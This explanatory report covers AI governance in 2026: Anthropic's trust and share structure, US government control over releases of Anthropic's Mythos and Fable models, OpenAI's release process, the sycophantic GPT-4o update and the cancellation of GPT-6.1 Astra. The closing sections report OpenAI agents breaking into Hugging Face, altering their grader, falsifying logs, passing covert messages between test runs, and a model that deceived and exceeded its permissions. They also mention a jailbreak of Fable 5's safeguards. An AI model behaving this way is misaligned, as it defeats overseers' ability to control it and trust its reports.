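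Anthropic's trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. The company's founders helped select the first five. In October 2026 the trust had four members and one vacancy. The chair was Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The others were Richard Fontaine, head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who joined that month (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*).

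The trustees choose directors, give advice, and receive advance notice of certain major steps, but they don't manage the company or set its strategy. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a close reading of the company's certificate of incorporation, found that the steps that require notice include transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the shares. A trustee who objected would still have to act through the directors. This indirect route probably explains why Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, describes the trust as able to block important decisions.

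It is harder to establish how shareholders could change or abolish the trust. When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it called it an experiment and reserved a way for large supermajorities of shareholders to alter it without the trustees' consent. But loops found no such override in the certificate as it stood in early October 2026. The certificate requires the trust's consent, as well as supermajorities of several other classes, to convert the trust's stock into ordinary shares. If the override still exists, it must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. A separate voting agreement, also unpublished, might bind the trustees to choose directors in particular ways.

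The trust agreement lets Anthropic, and groups of shareholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough, enforce its terms. These shareholders could sue the trustees for breaking the trust's rules, which is different from outvoting them.

### The share listing of November 2026

Anthropic listed its shares on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company expected to keep about $117 billion from the offering and a simultaneous private sale. Anthropic divided its stock into five classes so that it could raise this much without giving the buyers control. Its preliminary prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (Anthropic, 2026), and *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describe the classes.

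| Class | Main holders | Votes | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the founders | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total on general matters | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| N | Business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
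| T | The trust | Elects and removes most directors | No |

The Class F share is the main change. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that Anthropic's leaders had never had extra votes before. By Lichtenberg's figures, the seven founders each own about 240 million Class A shares, together roughly a tenth of the company. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, but doing so would not affect the Class F vote. Anthropic warned buyers in the filing that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter".

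A majority of the founders decides how to cast the Class F vote. While all seven remain, any four of them can win a general shareholder vote, and if only three were left, two could. When the founders can't agree, the Class F vote follows the split among Class A shares. The Class F share disappears once the founders' joint company has had fewer than three of them for 90 days. An Anthropic founder has more people to persuade than Zuckerberg or Musk, who each control their companies alone.

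The founders also gained control of another board seat. Before the listing, holders of common stock elected Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, while investors with preferred stock elected Yasmin Razavi of the venture firm Spark Capital. The Class F share now decides the election of all three, so outside investors can no longer elect a director of their own.

The trust kept its four seats, but Anthropic added a check on one of them. According to *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, one of the four directors is "designated". If the trust nominates someone for that seat, or removes its occupant without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and put the question to an employee vote.

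Daniela Amodei, a founder of Anthropic, sits on its nominating committee, which can challenge the trust's choices. The stock exchange allows this because Anthropic, like Meta, is exempt as a controlled company. Anthropic qualifies because the trust can elect most of the board, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report.

The founders elect three of the seven directors, and the trust can be sure of filling only three seats. If the committee and the employees rejected the trust's candidate for the seventh seat, neither side would have a majority until they agreed on someone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. This slightly overstates their power if they can only reject candidates, but a long deadlock might suit the founders nearly as well as overruling the trust.

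The trust had been without a working majority for months before the listing. Jay Kreps, one of the four directors it had elected, resigned in May 2026, and his seat was still empty in late October. That left three directors from the trust on a board of six. As loops points out, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie at that time unless he had a conflict of interest. So for at least five months he held the casting vote on a board where the trustees were entitled to a majority. The trustees still had the right to fill the fourth seat and could presumably have done so sooner.

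Anthropic also planned for a time without its founders. Once the Class F share lapses, the board will divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, so that no single election can replace all the directors. The trust's share does not expire. Mowshowitz expects the founders to run Anthropic until the Class F share lapses, and the trust to run it after that.

These rules concern who would win a disagreement between the founders, the trustees and the investors, which Anthropic has not ruled out. It calls the structure "novel" and gives it a separate set of risk factors in the prospectus. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance shareholders' financial interests against its mission and the interests of people its conduct affects, but there is no formula for doing so. Delaying a model could cost shareholders billions of dollars. They cannot vote out the directors who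 delayed it, but they can sell their shares, and a falling share price hurts employees who hold stock.

### Who approves a release at Anthropic

The share classes do not determine who may release a model, and Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power*, found the answer unclear from the prospectus. Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law programme at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen any explicit rule that such decisions go to the board. The board has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Both hold board seats filled by the trust.

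Under the October 2024 version of Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" decided together whether a model needed stronger safeguards and whether the company could deploy it. They had to share their decision and the evidence with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead, but they did not need approval from either. Anthropic has revised the policy several times since.

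The scaling officer under that version was Jared Kaplan, who, like Amodei, is a co-founder, and who is now one of the seven owners of the Class F share. A written policy gave the two men this authority, so using it did not make them an informal insider group. But they belong to a group of seven who have worked together since their time at OpenAI, and no policy governs what the seven discuss beforehand.

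Amodei has spoken more frankly than most chief executives about this concentration of power and has described it as almost accidental. When a television interviewer asked him in November 2025 who had elected him and Altman to make such decisions, he answered, "No one. Honestly, no one." In an essay two months later, he listed AI companies among those who might misuse powerful AI to seize control and argued that their governance deserves scrutiny.

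By August 2026 his company, Anthropic, was preparing to give him and his co-founders extra votes. This looks inconsistent, but the realistic alternative for a listed company was to let investors elect those three directors, and investors might have cared less about the mission. Anthropic argued in the filing, as quoted by KSL, that the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Even if this is true of the seven current founders, outsiders who accept the argument have to trust the judgment of the people whose power is in question.

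### How much the overseers can do

In November 2023, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Altman. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, a consumer group, overlooked this when he told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control over OpenAI is "illusory", since there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company. But Altman returned as chief executive within days, partly because the board knew too little. The new arrangements are worth having only if they would help overseers in a similar position.

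OpenAI's committee is better placed than Anthropic's trustees to get the facts. Kolter has the right to attend board meetings, though an observer there learns only what the directors learn. The foundation's right to call on the company's models and employees is much more useful, because the committee could commission its own tests or question the engineers who ran the original ones. It would need time and staff to do so, and Not For Private Gain argues that the committee must be well resourced to be effective.

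Anthropic's management prepares the notices that the trustees receive, and under the 2024 policy it also prepared the evidence they received about release decisions. Unless the unpublished trust agreement gives the trustees a right to demand more, they can't easily check what they are told. They may also struggle to interpret it. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety, and none of the four trustees in October 2026 had built a reputation in AI research. The trustees could partly make up for this by electing directors who know the field.

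Anthropic does better than OpenAI on independence. In response to doubts about its trustees' independence, Anthropic (2026) says that they hold no equity and are independent of management and investors. Since the trustees choose their own successors, an executive can't remove a trustee for asking awkward questions. Frazier still calls the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals", because so much depends on five people, and the founders helped choose the first ones.

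OpenAI's foundation and company had almost the same directors, including Altman, when the restructuring took effect. Kolter was the only foundation director who did not also sit on the company's board. A director on both boards has to oversee the company while helping to run it. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that for such people "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The foundation also has a reason to favour growth, because its warrant pays out only if the share price rises tenfold.

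OpenAI has made some concessions on this. Directors who sit on both boards must take yearly training on their separate duties, although the company's compliance officer helps to provide it. A majority of the company's directors must be independent, but the company's board judges who qualifies. OpenAI also agreed that within a year it would have a second director who serves only the foundation. In September 2026, about a month before that deadline, the foundation appointed Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who once worked at OpenAI and was one of Anthropic's first trustees. He is a non-voting observer on the company's board. The two foundation-only directors can raise concerns, but they cannot outvote the rest of the foundation's board.

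OpenAI's committee has a clear way to stop a product without dismissing anyone, which the 2023 board seems to have lacked in practice. Employees threatened to leave when that board dismissed a popular chief executive, but they would be much less likely to do so over a model released a month late. Anthropic's trustees have no comparable power. If they disagreed with a release, they would have to persuade the directors they had elected, or replace them and hope that the new ones acted in time.

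Replacing directors, or having them dismiss a chief executive, could still provoke a staff revolt at either company. Anthropic has at least given its employees a formal role in one kind of dispute, where they could vote on the designated director without walking out. They might not side with the trustees, since many own shares and work for the founders every day.

OpenAI's overseers also have the backing of public officials. Bonta told Fortune (2025) that his office had secured concessions to ensure that "safety will be prioritized", and the memorandum allows either side to take a dispute to court in San Francisco. Senior OpenAI executives must be available to meet Bonta's officials every quarter, and members of the foundation's board twice a year, but the officials will hear about the company's operations mainly from the company, at meetings whose agenda it helps to set. Nobody outside Anthropic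 has an agreement with it like OpenAI's memorandum, so enforcing Anthropic's trust is largely up to the company and its bigger shareholders.

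## Anthropic's strongest models and the US government in 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, and said it would not release it to the public. Only organisations that Anthropic had picked could use it. Within three months US officials had a say in who could use the company's strongest models, and in June they forced two of them off the market for nearly three weeks.

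### The restricted release of Mythos

Anthropic's reason was that Mythos was too good at hacking. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in OpenBSD, a system known for its security, had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Anthropic expected other developers to match Mythos's abilities soon and wanted the people who maintain important software to fix its flaws first.

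The programme, called Project Glasswing, began with 11 named partners, including Apple, Microsoft, Google, Amazon's cloud business and the bank JPMorgan Chase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic later gave a more definite criterion in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026): a successful attack on a partner's code could be catastrophic and, in most cases, affect more than 100 million people. New partners also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements.

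These are sensible criteria, but Anthropic wrote them and judged who met them. Neither announcement names the people who drew up the list or describes a way for rejected organisations to appeal. Early access was also commercially valuable. The security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks got a tool that smaller competitors could not buy, and Google and Amazon had large business dealings with Anthropic. No evidence has emerged that this influenced the choice, and any list of companies whose software the world depends on would have included Google and Amazon. Anthropic itself suggested that an independent body might eventually be better suited to run the work.

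Lowenkron and Anderson report in *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House* that a small group in a private online forum gained access to Mythos on the day of the announcement, despite the restriction.

### The Pentagon dispute

Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon when it announced Mythos. Earlier in the year, talks had broken down over what the military could do with Anthropic's models on classified systems. According to the Al Habtoor Research Centre, a think tank, the company refused to allow unrestricted use for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded by labelling Anthropic a supply chain risk, which effectively barred defence contractors from using its technology. The government usually reserves that label for foreign adversaries, as Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) notes. The dispute went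 to two federal courts.

The case for Anthropic is that a supplier may decide what it sells and on what terms. The Pentagon was free to buy from another company, and OpenAI signed a classified contract the day after the government acted against Anthropic, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. A supplier may also know better than its customer how a model fails. On a classified network, as in Google's case, the contract is the company's last chance to limit how its model is used.

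The case for the Pentagon's position is that a few executives should not decide for an elected government. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Congress that an "ideological lunatic" was running Anthropic and "shouldn't have a sole decision-making over what we do". The argument is serious despite the insult. Voters can remove a government that abuses surveillance, and Congress and the courts can restrain it, but nobody elected Dario Amodei, as he has admitted. If every capable supplier imposed the same two conditions, the companies would in effect be writing defence policy.

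The objection to leaving an AI supplier's executives in charge grows stronger as the government depends more on that supplier. Anthropic's refusal settled little beyond what Anthropic itself would do, because the Pentagon could sign with OpenAI a day later. The supply-chain label is hard to defend on those facts, since the Pentagon could have declined to buy Claude without stopping its contractors from using it. Mythos made the government more dependent on Anthropic. Agencies began testing it despite the label, and the White House began repairing relations with the company because it needed the model.

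The Pentagon's conduct raised a similar problem on the government's side. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, told Axios that "regulating by contract" gives enormous power to whichever agency negotiates the contract. The contract's terms become the whole administration's policy, and agencies that dislike them start looking for exceptions.

Most staff at rival companies who spoke publicly took Anthropic's side. About 900 Google and OpenAI employees signed the February letter, backing a competitor against a customer their own employers wanted. OpenAI, xAI and later Google nevertheless accepted terms that allow any lawful government use. The Google signatories were a small minority of the company's staff, so the letter is poor evidence of what the rest thought.

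### The White House's request

In mid-April the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, arranged to meet Amodei to ask him about Mythos (Boak and O'Brien, 2026, *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO*). Anthropic then proposed adding about 70 organisations to the 50 or so that already had access. By the end of the month officials had told the company they opposed the expansion.

White House officials worried about the model falling into the wrong hands and about computing power. According to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits*, officials including David Sacks, an AI adviser to the president, believed that Anthropic had less computing power than its competitors. More users might therefore slow the model down for the government, whose National Security Agency (NSA) was already using it. So the government was acting partly as a regulator and partly as a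 customer protecting its own supply. Anthropic replied that computing power was "not a constraint".

Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* points out that the White House had no specific authority to block a model and no stated threshold for doing so, and that Anthropic could in theory have ignored the request. But Anthropic was already in court with one part of the government and had good reason not to anger the rest. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime". In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the officials had real authority over the release without formal authority.

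On 2 June, after several weeks of talks with the government and others, Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. Five weeks earlier, the officials had objected to adding half that number. Anthropic did not explain why the officials had changed their minds.

### The executive order of 2 June

President Trump signed an executive order on frontier models the same day. He had pulled an earlier draft on 21 May, reportedly because he feared it would hold American companies back in competition with Chinese ones. That draft would have asked developers to share their models with the government for up to 90 days before release, according to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026). The final version cut this to 30 days.

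Under the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the government uses a classified process to test how well a model can hack. The director of the NSA then determines whether the model is a "covered frontier model". A developer can give officials access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and can work with officials to choose those partners. All of this is voluntary. The order gave officials 60 days to work out the details, including the threshold for a covered model. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the scheme will have gaps if major developers decline to take part.

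A president can direct federal agencies by executive order, but needs a legal basis to impose duties on private companies. Trump's order invokes no statute, as a Just Security commentary points out, and compulsory licensing would have required one. So the order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". But the disclaimer applies only to the section on frontier models, and another clause preserves agencies' existing legal powers. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used one of those powers.

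### The export controls of 12 June

Anthropic released two new models on 9 June. Claude Fable 5 was for everyone, and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, was for a small number of Glasswing partners. On Friday 12 June the Commerce Department ordered the company to deny both models to all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. According to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, the ban covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, so it also applied to internal deployment. Because Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, it shut off both models for everyone.

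Anthropic and the government explain the order differently. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces it to a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify several software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic says its tests found that much weaker models, including its own Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If so, attackers could still get elsewhere what they lost when Fable 5 was withdrawn. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a senior official instead blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in dealing with the vulnerabilities, which the official said had damaged the government's trust. Both accounts could be true, because the official was criticizing Anthropic's reaction, while Anthropic was defending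 the model.

Unlike the April request, this was a formal legal act. Commerce can confidentially notify a company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Bloomberg published the letter to Anthropic on 16 June. The letter relied on two kinds of export: sending the model abroad, and a "deemed export", in which a company releases controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States.

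The Harvard Law Review's blog essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the legal case weak. One of the regulations that Commerce cited concerns military intelligence in certain countries, such as Russia and China, but the letter covered foreigners from every country. Commerce also cited a better-fitting statute, which allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. But users receive only a model's answers, not its weights or code, and Commerce has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules.

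Commerce could reply that answers are enough, because a rival can train its own model on a large number of them, a practice called distillation that Anthropic has often complained of. But the deemed-export rule leaves out object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a skilled engineer can work back from it to the source code, so it would be odd to treat a chatbot's answers more strictly. Legion Legaltech, a legal technology company, sued over the directive on 23 June.

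The government first eased its controls on 26 June, when it let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and agencies, according to *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026). It then lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Foreign Glasswing partners waited longer for Mythos 5 while Anthropic and the government discussed their access. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, though it also refuses more harmless requests.

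### OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. Instead it offered a preview to a small group of partners, and Altman wrote that this was "bad news" and that the government had asked for it. OpenAI said it had told the government about the partners' participation, but RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) describes the partners as vetted by the government, which would mean the government could also reject them.

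According to RANE, OpenAI also said that such arrangements should not become the "long-term default". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch by the company.

Officials cited no law for the request, and the voluntary scheme in the June order did not exist yet. OpenAI could have refused, but Anthropic's best models had been off the market for two weeks.

### Licensing in all but name

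In *The Many Open Questions*, published by the legal site Lawfare, Adam Conner (2026) of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that these steps add up to a "de facto" licensing system. A fuller version that Conner wrote for the think tank accepts that no single step created such a system, but argues that the government now sets the standard a model must meet and decides who gets it early and when the public can have it. It also argues that companies that know what happened to Anthropic will treat a government request as an order.

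People with quite different politics agree. On the day OpenAI limited GPT-5.6, a commentator at the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation wrote in *What Should Be Done* (2026) that the supposedly voluntary order had turned out to be the start of compulsory preapproval.

Two unnamed sources told CNBC that the administration was dictating which organisations could use new frontier models, a choice that Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). But a White House official told CNBC that the White House does not approve companies' releases.

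Altman's reaction is good evidence for Conner's view, since he plainly would not have limited GPT-5.6 otherwise. Anthropic's behaviour also fits. When it announced the return of Fable 5, it promised officials earlier access to important new models, staff to help test them and substantial computing power. It had worked with government testers for almost two years and might have offered some of this anyway, but it was hardly in a position to offer less. But the clearest cases involve only two companies over a few months, and in both the government soon allowed the models' release.

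If this is licensing, it lacks most of what makes licensing tolerable, such as a known standard and the right to appeal against a refusal. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the June action the worst version of a licensing regime because it was arbitrary and came after the release. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that such volatility also undermines AI governance in other countries.

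### From one small group to another

In April a few people at Anthropic chose who could use Mythos. By July, if CNBC's sources are right, a few administration officials also had to approve such choices. Conner gives two hypothetical examples of how officials could abuse this power. They could let the Republican National Committee have a new model before an election and keep it from the Democratic National Committee, or they could hold up one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which the president's family had invested. Conner accepts that another administration might have acted against Mythos too, but this one was already fighting Anthropic in court.

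Unlike executives, officials serve an elected president, Congress can question them, and judges can overturn what they do. These restraints work only if there is something on record to question or overturn. The export controls were the most drastic step but also the easiest to challenge. The public could read the letter within four days, and a company had sued within eleven. The requests about Mythos and GPT-5.6 produced no comparable document, and it is hard to see what anyone could have asked a court to cancel.

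Anthropic and OpenAI still decide what to build and when to offer it, but officials can now hold it back, so a release needs the agreement of two small groups. This guards against a reckless company but does little to prevent favouritism, because executives and officials who get on well can agree to leave someone out, and the excluded party may never learn whether the company or the government objected.

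Anthropic has asked Congress to put the process into law and apply it equally to all frontier developers. Written rules would suit Anthropic, which had fared worst without them. The company has also made its own procedure for choosing users more formal. Since October, security professionals have been able to apply for one of three levels of access instead of waiting for an invitation to Glasswing.

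### The unpublished framework

The administration finished the voluntary framework at the start of August and went through it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the administration had no plans to publish it. The framework had still not been released by mid-October, according to Conner. Outsiders therefore did not know which models it covered or whether a participating company could also share its model with a foreign government.

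Some of this secrecy has a reasonable security justification. A test of hacking ability shows which attacks the government fears most, and perhaps which of its systems are exposed to them. A developer who knew the questions could train a model to do badly on them and keep it below the threshold. Companies also need to know that officials will protect the information they hand over. The Congressional Research Service warns that a government store of sensitive model details would itself attract hackers.

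This justifies keeping the tests secret, but not the procedure. The June order requires only the testing process to be classified, not the framework. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* accepts that some technical detail should stay classified, and suggests a public measure of computing power or capability so that developers know whether the government will review their model. Most of the companies' own staff also have no security clearance, as a critic points out in *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing*, so they can't find out what terms their employer has accepted or object to them. Officials could at least publish how many models they have reviewed and how often they asked for a delay, which would be of little use to an attacker.

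## Two release decisions at OpenAI, GPT-4o and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's rules for releasing its models are public, unlike the White House's framework, but they did not determine either of the company's two best-known release decisions. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, even though some of its own testers had doubts. It withdrew the update within days. In September 2026 it cancelled a stronger model, GPT-6.1 Astra, shortly before the planned launch. The public doesn't know who made either decision.

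### The release process on paper

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) deals only with severe harm, meaning harm that kills or badly injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. It covers three abilities that could cause such harm: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, hacking, and speeding up AI research. Each has two thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it makes an existing danger significantly worse, for instance by helping someone with only basic training make a known biological weapon. It reaches "Critical" if it creates a new kind of danger, for instance by breaking into many well-protected systems without human help.

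A High model needs adequate safeguards before release. A Critical model also needs them during development, and in 2025 OpenAI said it would halt development of such a model until it had worked out what those safeguards should be.

Before a release, staff run automated tests and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of senior staff from several parts of the company. The group judges whether the model has crossed a threshold, and can ask outside experts to study it more closely. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff also write a report on the planned safeguards. The group can then recommend release, ask for more tests, or recommend stronger safeguards. The chief executive or his delegate then decides.

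The group has little independence. OpenAI's leadership appoints its members for one-year terms and picks the chair, whose decision is final within the group. The group cannot "filibuster", so leadership can decide without it. The board can reverse a decision, and its Safety and Security Committee can demand reports. Any employee can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with some limits for sensitive material. This gives staff outside the inner circle at least a chance of learning that leadership overruled its advisers.

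Leadership also decides on changes to the framework, with advice from the group. The person the thresholds are supposed to restrain can therefore change them, subject to the board. If a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own, though it has promised to announce this and to remain stricter than the competitor.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" and points out that only its hacking thresholds trigger safeguards against a misaligned model. This is a considerable gap, because the thresholds measure a model's capabilities, while the problems with both GPT-4o and GPT-6.1 Astra were in their behavior.

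OpenAI wrote a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with Californian and EU law. It also covers the risks of manipulation and of losing control of a model. In it, OpenAI commits not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is too high, and to record its reasons when it accepts a risk. But OpenAI describes most of the levels for loss of control as "exploratory", so they leave a lot to the judgment of whoever applies them.

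### The dispute over the Preparedness team

The Safety Advisory Group relies on evidence from others, and much of it was the responsibility of OpenAI's Preparedness team, which assessed whether models could cause a catastrophe and designed ways to prevent one. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July and given its work to senior staff in existing teams, with separate people in charge of biology and hacking. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the company called this streamlining before a share listing, and nobody seems to have lost a job.

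OpenAI denied the Financial Times report. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson said, adding that research leaders for hacking, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The newspaper did not withdraw its report.

Both accounts describe specialists in charge of separate subjects, and they differ mostly on whether those specialists still make up a team. Constantin worried that no single team had an overall view any more. If OpenAI's description is right, one executive, Jain, has that view and is therefore the obvious person for Altman to consult about a release, whatever the Safety Advisory Group's formal role.

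### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Almost everything known about the GPT-4o decision comes from OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a fairly candid account published a week after the launch. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI scores its models' answers with several reward signals and trains the models to give high-scoring answers more often. For this update, it added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that this signal and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check. The updated model flattered users, went along with their doubts and anger, and urged them to act on impulse.

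OpenAI had several kinds of evidence before the launch:

| Check | What OpenAI learned |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good results |
| Safety tests that could block a launch | Mostly about malicious users, with some on topics such as suicide; none measured flattery |
| Trial with a small number of users | They seemed to like the update |
| Hands-on sessions with expert testers | Some said the model "felt" slightly off |

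The expert testers were experienced model designers who spent hours talking to each new version. Some worried about the update's tone and style, but none explicitly reported flattery. OpenAI had to decide whether their concerns alone justified holding the update back, and launched it because users in the trial had liked it. It later said this was "the wrong call".

The trial was a poor check for flattery because OpenAI judged it partly by users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it had just trained the model to earn. A model that had learned to flatter people would do well in such a trial. The testers' opinions did not depend on those ratings, which was a reason to give them more weight than they got.

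Still, the testers could not say what was wrong, and a company that held back every update that seemed slightly off to someone would release very little. The decision looks worse because OpenAI had been discussing the risk of flattery in GPT-4o for some time and had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but had not made any of that work part of its release process.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the model's behavior was clearly a problem, and that night the company changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

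OpenAI then promised to start treating deception, unreliability and personality problems as possible reasons to block a launch, even when it could not measure them exactly and the user trial looked good. It also promised to test for flattery, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce small updates along with their known limitations. The Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI had revised nine days before the rollout began, does not include flattering users among the severe harms it covers.

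### The return of GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users were furious. Some had built their work around the old model, and others had grown attached to it and found its successor cold. Within about a day Altman promised to bring GPT-4o back for paying subscribers, and within a week they could select the ordinary version again, though not the April update.

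OpenAI removed GPT-4o because it wanted to replace a confusing list of models with one. It had not presented the removal as a safety measure, so it would be too strong to say that the public overturned a safety decision. But OpenAI had also advertised GPT-5 as less likely to flatter users, and the protest led the company to restore the more flattering model to the people most attached to it.

Public pressure can therefore work against a safety judgment as well as for one. People objected to Grok's images largely on behalf of those in the photographs, while GPT-4o's defenders wanted the product for themselves. Their protest had much the same weakness as the thumbs-up button, because it reflected what users liked, which is not always what is good for them. OpenAI also gave up little by bringing back a popular model, and doing so pleased its customers, so its quick reversal doesn't show that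 users could have forced a concession the company was determined to refuse.

### The Hugging Face break-in

By the time of the second decision, OpenAI had much more reason to worry about its models' behaviour. In July 2026, its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data for AI developers, though nobody had told them to. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the company was testing how well the agents could hack and had reduced their safeguards for the test.

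The agents also interfered with the people and systems checking them. Rosenbacke and colleagues, drawing on the United Nations panel's brief, report that agents altered the program that graded them, falsified their own activity logs, and passed messages between test runs that were meant to be separate. OpenAI wiped the message board the agents were using, but they built another within days after testing resumed.

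OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. It had paused about two weeks of training meant to prepare models for release, and put its largest planned run on hold. It also made a new kind of monitoring compulsory for its most capable training runs. The monitoring examines a model's internal activity at every token (a fragment of text), is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes, and adds about 20% to the computing required.

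OpenAI rewrote the framework just after finding that its next model, Astra, might be its first to reach the Critical threshold for hacking. It confirmed this in *Path to Astra* on 1 September and released GPT-6 Astra later that month with stronger safeguards. The timing is not suspicious in itself, because the company had said in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that threshold. But the same leadership was deciding the rules for a Critical model while it had one waiting for release.

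On 27 September, The Guardian reported that OpenAI had halted the training of its latest models amid mounting reports of agents going rogue.

### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

The next day The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. OpenAI confirmed the report within hours and said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

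According to Kanchwala, in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, Jain told the press that the model had done worse than its predecessor on two of the tests. One tested whether it stayed within its permissions, and the other whether it accurately reported what it had done. The model showed a high level of deception and tended to go beyond its instructions without checking back.

These two faults are worse together. If an agent oversteps its instructions but reports this honestly, the user can correct the agent and undo the damage, but if it hides what it did, the user may never find out. The risk was greater because OpenAI expected the model to be much better at working without human help, as Gangwar (2026) describes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*.

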